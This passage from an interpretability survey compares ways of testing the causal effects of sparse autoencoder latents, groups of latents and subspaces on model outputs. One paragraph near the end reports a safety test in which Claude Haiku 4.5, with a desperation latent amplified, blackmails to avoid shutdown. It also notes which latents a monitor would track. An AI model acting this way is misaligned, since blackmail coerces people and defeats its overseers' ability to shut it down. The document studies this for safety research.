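For the "Turkish" example in the opening section, Guo and colleagues scored latents with a measure of importance that allows for correlation between them, then applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction for multiple tests. This left 39 latents for the task of naming a country's language. The top latent had a test statistic of 12.2 but barely affected the answer, while the one ranked 23rd had a statistic of 6.5 and a much larger effect. The size of the edit doesn't explain the difference in effect, because ablating the top latent changed the activations four times as much. Both associations may be real, but the procedure doesn't test whether a latent affects the answer.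 Enkhbayar's knockoff selection has the same limit, since it too uses only observed activations and labels.

Guo and colleagues also proved that observed activations don't in general determine the effect of an edit. Let F(x) be the output of the rest of the model for an activation x. Let ζ be a direction perpendicular to every difference between activations that ordinary prompts produce, and let x₁ be one of those activations. Now define a second model with the output

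G(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

The added term is zero on every ordinary prompt, so F and G give the same outputs there. Any correlation, test or probe on these prompts also gives the same result for both. But adding a vector u to the activation changes G's output by u · ζ more than it changes F's. If part of u lies outside the space of observed differences, we can choose ζ to give the edit an effect of any size, positive or negative.

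The argument applies only to directions that ordinary prompts leave unexplored, and a large, varied body of text might leave few. The experiments left many, because each set of comparable prompts had at most 11 members. The differences between them therefore spanned at most ten dimensions, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside those dimensions.

A researcher with access to the model's weights can instead use its gradient. The predicted effect of an edit is the gradient multiplied by the edit, and one backward pass is enough to compute this for every latent. In the opening section's comparison with real ablations, gradients predicted the direction of the effect far better than linear probes did. Guo and colleagues ran the comparison on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with tasks such as factual recall and arithmetic.

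The probes did worse than chance, partly because of their design. Each probe read only the last token, so it predicted no change if the latent was inactive there, and the comparison counted that as a miss. Probes that average over all tokens largely avoid this problem, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the gradient-based effect in 16–54% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of average.

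Guo and colleagues also selected sets of up to ten latents by their gradient-based effects and ablated them on new prompts. These sets had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task. They had larger effects than sets from the multiple-testing selection in 23 of the 28, but the confidence interval for this advantage included zero.

Interventions can also distinguish copies that association can't. Suppose two coordinates of the activation are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first coordinate predicts that raising it by 1 will raise the output by 1, but doing so has no effect. As discussed earlier, when two latents measure one feature equally well, there is no fact about which is the true predictor. But if they have different decoder directions, there can still be a fact about which one the model's later layers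 use.

### When one latent covers for another

Sometimes the later layers use both latents, and ablating either one alone does little because the other still supports the same answer. Suppose each of two latents adds 4 to the log-odds of an answer, where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). The baseline is the log-odds with both latents ablated. These are the probabilities of the answer for two baselines:

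| Baseline log-odds | Both active | One ablated | Both ablated | Sum of the two single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.998 | 0.881 | 0.119 | −0.23 | −0.88 |
| −6 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.002 | −1.52 | −0.88 |

With a baseline of −2, the output is saturated, so one latent is nearly enough to keep the probability close to 1. Ablating either latent alone lowers the probability by 0.12, and a researcher who added the two effects would miss almost three quarters of the joint effect. With a baseline of −6, the answer needs both latents, so each appears responsible for most of the effect. The two single effects add up to a drop of 1.52, although a probability can't fall by more than 1.

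A gradient can miss saturation too. With a baseline of −2 and both latents active, it predicts a fall of only 0.01 from ablating each latent. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that gradients underestimated the effects of latents in some early parts of a model. Averaging the gradient at ten points between the original value and the edited one gave better estimates. In the example here, averaging over the whole path would recover the full fall of 0.88 from ablating both latents together.

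Measuring log-odds instead of probabilities removes this problem, because the effects are then −4, −4 and −8. But the model's later layers also have nonlinear steps that can saturate. Guo and colleagues saw a possible case when they ablated two different sets of ten latents on a prompt about Italy's most widely spoken language. For each set, the summed gradient predictions implied that the probability of "Italian" would rise, but it fell from 0.622 to 0.562 with one set and to 0.593 with the other. The single ablations they tried on that prompt had stayed close to the predictions made for them. This was one prompt in an example chosen after the main analysis, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

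Ma, Mei and Sala tested additivity more broadly in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026). For each prompt they took the 16 most active latents, removed hundreds of random subsets of them, and recorded the model's output each time. They fitted one effect per latent on some subsets and predicted the outputs for the rest. Across three models and six behaviours, the predicted and actual rankings of the subsets had an average correlation of 0.978. Adding a term for every pair of latents raised it to 0.996.

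So the effects of a prompt's strongest latents nearly add up. But these latents come from one dictionary and probably include few near-duplicates, so the result is weak evidence about fragments of a single concept. Steering effects were much less additive. When Ma and colleagues combined 16 published steering directions in Llama 3.1 8B and measured the response on exam questions, the directions' individual effects predicted the ranking with a correlation of 0.587. Including pairwise interactions raised this to 0.779, which still left much unexplained.

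### Joint ablation of several latents

In experiments on real models, single latents often have small effects while sets of latents have large ones. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), suppressing one latent at a time barely changed an image classifier's predictions, while ablating parts of the input had much larger effects. The classifier's evidence seems spread across several latents and places in the image.

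*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports joint ablations for tasks that a language model learns from examples in its prompt. On one task, ablating nine selected latents together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating random sets of nine, matched for how often and how strongly the latents fire, left accuracy at 93.6% on average. This control matters because removing more of the activation tends to do more damage, whatever the latents represent. The result shows that the model depends on something in the selected set, but not that all nine latents are necessary.

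Marks and colleagues used joint ablation to remove a bias. They trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted profession perfectly. Using gradient-based estimates, they found 67 latents in Pythia-70M that influenced the classifier, and a person judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. They then tested it on biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated:

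| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| 55 random latents ablated | 61.8% | 87.5% |
| 55 chosen latents ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% |

After the ablation, the classifier's answers matched gender barely more often than chance. This supports a causal claim about the set of ablated features, and the researchers didn't need to know how gender was divided among them.

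### Modules of latents that fire together

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, compared groups with single latents directly. They worked with Gemma 2 2B and an SAE of 16,384 latents at each layer, and built the groups from individual prompts:

1. At each layer, keep every latent that is among the five most active on some token.
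2. Link two latents in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens have a correlation above 0.9.
3. Drop latents that fire on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text.
4. Treat each connected set of the remaining latents as a module.

Since the links run between layers, a module can contain copies of a latent at successive layers, which a layer-by-layer search would count separately. The modules were also fairly consistent across prompts. For example, the main module for China was identical whether the prompt asked about the country's capital or its currency. Grouping the latents by their published descriptions would have worked poorly, because none of the descriptions for latents in the modules from prompts about Spain mentioned Spain.

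To test the modules, Deng and colleagues ablated one and amplified another. Ablating "China" and amplifying "Nigeria", for example, should make the model answer a question about China's capital with "Abuja". They also swapped relations, such as capital and language, and sometimes swapped both at once. For facts about ten countries, they repeated the experiment using only the single latent with the largest effect from each module:

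| What they changed | Country facts, modules | Country facts, single latents | Translation, modules | Verb forms, modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 96% | 83% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation | 93% | 83% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 75% | 64% | 19% |

Editing whole modules was more reliable, but editing single latents succeeded at least three quarters of the time on country facts. The modules' advantage could come partly from editing more latents at more layers, and the comparison did not include random modules of the same size. The edits were fairly specific, though. With a country or relation module ablated, the model still answered all the questions about other countries and relations correctly, and its accuracy on translation was 93%.

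The modules are less suitable for formal tests for two reasons. First, the researchers chose which modules represented each concept and relation partly by looking at the effects of ablating them, and merged several for translation and verbs. They then steered with differently worded prompts about the same concepts. Second, they didn't keep the SAE's reconstruction error in place when they edited latents.

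Like other methods that group latents by co-occurrence, this one can't join a parent latent to a child that has absorbed its cases. A "China" module might therefore omit a latent that carries the same information in an unusual context, and that latent could preserve the model's answer after the module is ablated.

### Groups made for one prompt

Researchers who trace a model's computation also group latents by hand. An attribution graph maps how a model reached one output. Its nodes include the latents active on the prompt, and its edges estimate their direct effects on one another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) built such graphs with latents from cross-layer transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict what parts of the model's layers compute instead of reconstructing an activation.

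One of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts asks for the acronym of the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", with the N already given. Three latents respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, only the word's first letter matters, and all three latents promote the same later latents, so the researchers merge them into one "supernode". They test a supernode by reversing the activations of all its members together and checking whether later groups respond as the graph predicts. For instance, reversing the "Digital" or "Analytics" supernode weakened the group that promotes an answer beginning "DA".

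This grouping is specific to the task. If a prompt asked whether "digital" was capitalised, merging the three latents might hide differences that matter. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes group latents by the contexts in which they fire, and sometimes by their effects or connections, depending on the claim. They tried automatic clustering, but no method covered all the groupings they needed.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates more of this by using a language model to group latents based on their descriptions. In 100 questions about capitals that required two steps of reasoning, the method found a group for the intermediate step 97 times. It ignores where the latents are in the model and prompt and how they influence one another, so it can group latents that have similar descriptions but different effects.

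*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses effects directly, though it groups neurons instead of latents. Neurons in a group must respond to similar input tokens and promote similar outputs. Arora and colleagues often saw neurons that responded to similar inputs but pushed the output in opposite directions. With 16 groups, only 0.1% of pairs within a group had completely opposing effects on the output, compared with 14.4% for standard k-means clustering of the same information.

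Members with opposite effects are a particular problem for joint ablation. If one latent raises the log-odds of an answer by 3 and another lowers them by 3, ablating both may change nothing, even though each latent affects the answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore want all members of a supernode to affect later nodes in the same direction.

Cancellation and saturation also undermine testing from coarse groups down to single latents. Those procedures rely on the fact that an informative latent makes every group that contains it informative. With joint ablation, a group can have no effect although its members do, so a top-down search would stop too early. Conversely, if an output has a hard ceiling and either of two latents is enough to reach it, ablating one has no effect but ablating both does. The pair is then the smallest unit with an effect, and more data won't narrow the finding to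 one latent.

### Similar latents with different effects

Merging latents that look alike can also hide a real difference. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), an informal report of preliminary work, describes a model answering "What is the color of a sapphire?" Three active latents seem related to blue, judging by the texts they fire on and the words they promote. Inhibiting one changes the answer from "blue" to "red", but inhibiting either of the others doesn't change it. On closer inspection, one of those two seems to represent colour in general, and the other the red-green-blue system for encoding colours.

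Two "green" latents, A and B, give a stronger example. Both fire on a question about the colour of grass, but only inhibiting B changes the answer to "Red". A has a causal role in a different behaviour. It mostly feeds later latents about hex codes, the strings of digits and letters that specify colours on web pages. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and inhibited A, the answer changed from the code for green to the code for blue.

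A group test on the grass question would have found a strong effect for the pair, and a researcher might have wrongly credited A by concluding that the model names colours with a two-latent "green" group. Redundancy doesn't explain A's lack of effect here, because inhibiting B changed the answer while A was still active. To find out whether A contributes anything, a researcher could compare inhibiting both latents with inhibiting B alone.

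Anthropic also tested how well descriptions reveal such differences. The researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents, in each of which only one latent steered the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the latents in each group by how likely they were to be the one that steered. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given only the texts on which each latent fires most strongly. Adding the words each latent promotes and the later latents it usually feeds improved the score to 0.355. The test suggests that similar examples are weak evidence of similar effects, but it doesn't show how common such groups are, because the researchers selected them for this property.

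Whether a causal claim is about one latent or a group of related latents can matter for safety. Anthropic examined several latents related to desperation in a test where an AI assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses, but amplifying one of the latents made it blackmail. Amplifying the others had no effect. Only the first latent fed later latents about experiencing desperation and acting on it, while the others fed latents about discussing it. A monitor based on the whole group would also respond to harmless discussions of desperation.

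Causal similarity, described earlier, would separate latents like these, but only if the comparison covers the relevant behaviours. The two "green" latents differ on questions about grass and hex codes, so a sample without such questions might miss the difference.

### Directions and subspaces

An ablation changes an activation vector, and different dictionaries can divide the same change among different latents. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares the effect of ablating a latent with the effect of ablating its closest match in another SAE. It also scores replacements built from several latents, because the second SAE may have split the original one.

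Researchers can avoid the dictionary's divisions by editing a direction instead. If u is a direction of length 1, they can remove it from the activation x by replacing x with

x − (u · x)u

For a subspace with several dimensions, let the columns of U be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span it. The edited activation is then

x − UUᵀx

Rotating the columns within the subspace changes U but not UUᵀ, so the edit doesn't depend on how anyone divides the subspace into directions.

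The toy model of absorption shows the difference. Each edit removes the following from an input with both parent and child, whose activation is p + c:

| Edit | Without absorption | With full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the parent latent | p | nothing |
| Ablate the parent and child latents | p + c | p + c |
| Remove the direction p | p | p |

Ablating the family gives the same result in both dictionaries, but it also removes the child feature. Testing a claim about the parent feature alone requires the direction p, which the "short" experiment used to separate the first letter from the rest of the word.

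To do that, Chanin and colleagues needed a probe trained on labelled first letters. Marks and colleagues object to such supervised methods because researchers must have a hypothesis before they start. A probe can find only the concept it was trained on, whereas researchers can use an SAE to notice concepts nobody thought to label. The probe direction is also learned from associations, so Guo and colleagues' argument about correlations applies to it too. Even if a direction classifies perfectly, researchers still need an intervention to show that the model uses it.

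Removing a direction can be less selective than ablating a latent. Ablating a latent leaves the activation unchanged wherever the latent is inactive, but removing a direction changes every activation that has a component along it. In a model with superposition, this weakens unrelated features that overlap with the direction.

Some methods look for subspaces without labels, including the one in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) and the block-sparse featurizers described earlier. These methods still have some of the original difficulty, because the subspaces depend on training choices and a feature can still split across blocks.

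Treating a subspace as one unit also discards the dictionary's division of it, which can be informative. Ma and colleagues compared each set of 16 latents with random rotations that spanned the same subspace and had the same total contribution. In all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, the sum of the single effects explained more of the variation in the output for the original latents than for the rotated directions. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it left about 2% unexplained with the original latents and 12% with the rotated directions. An SAE's divisions are partly arbitrary, but they fit how the model uses its activations better than random divisions do.
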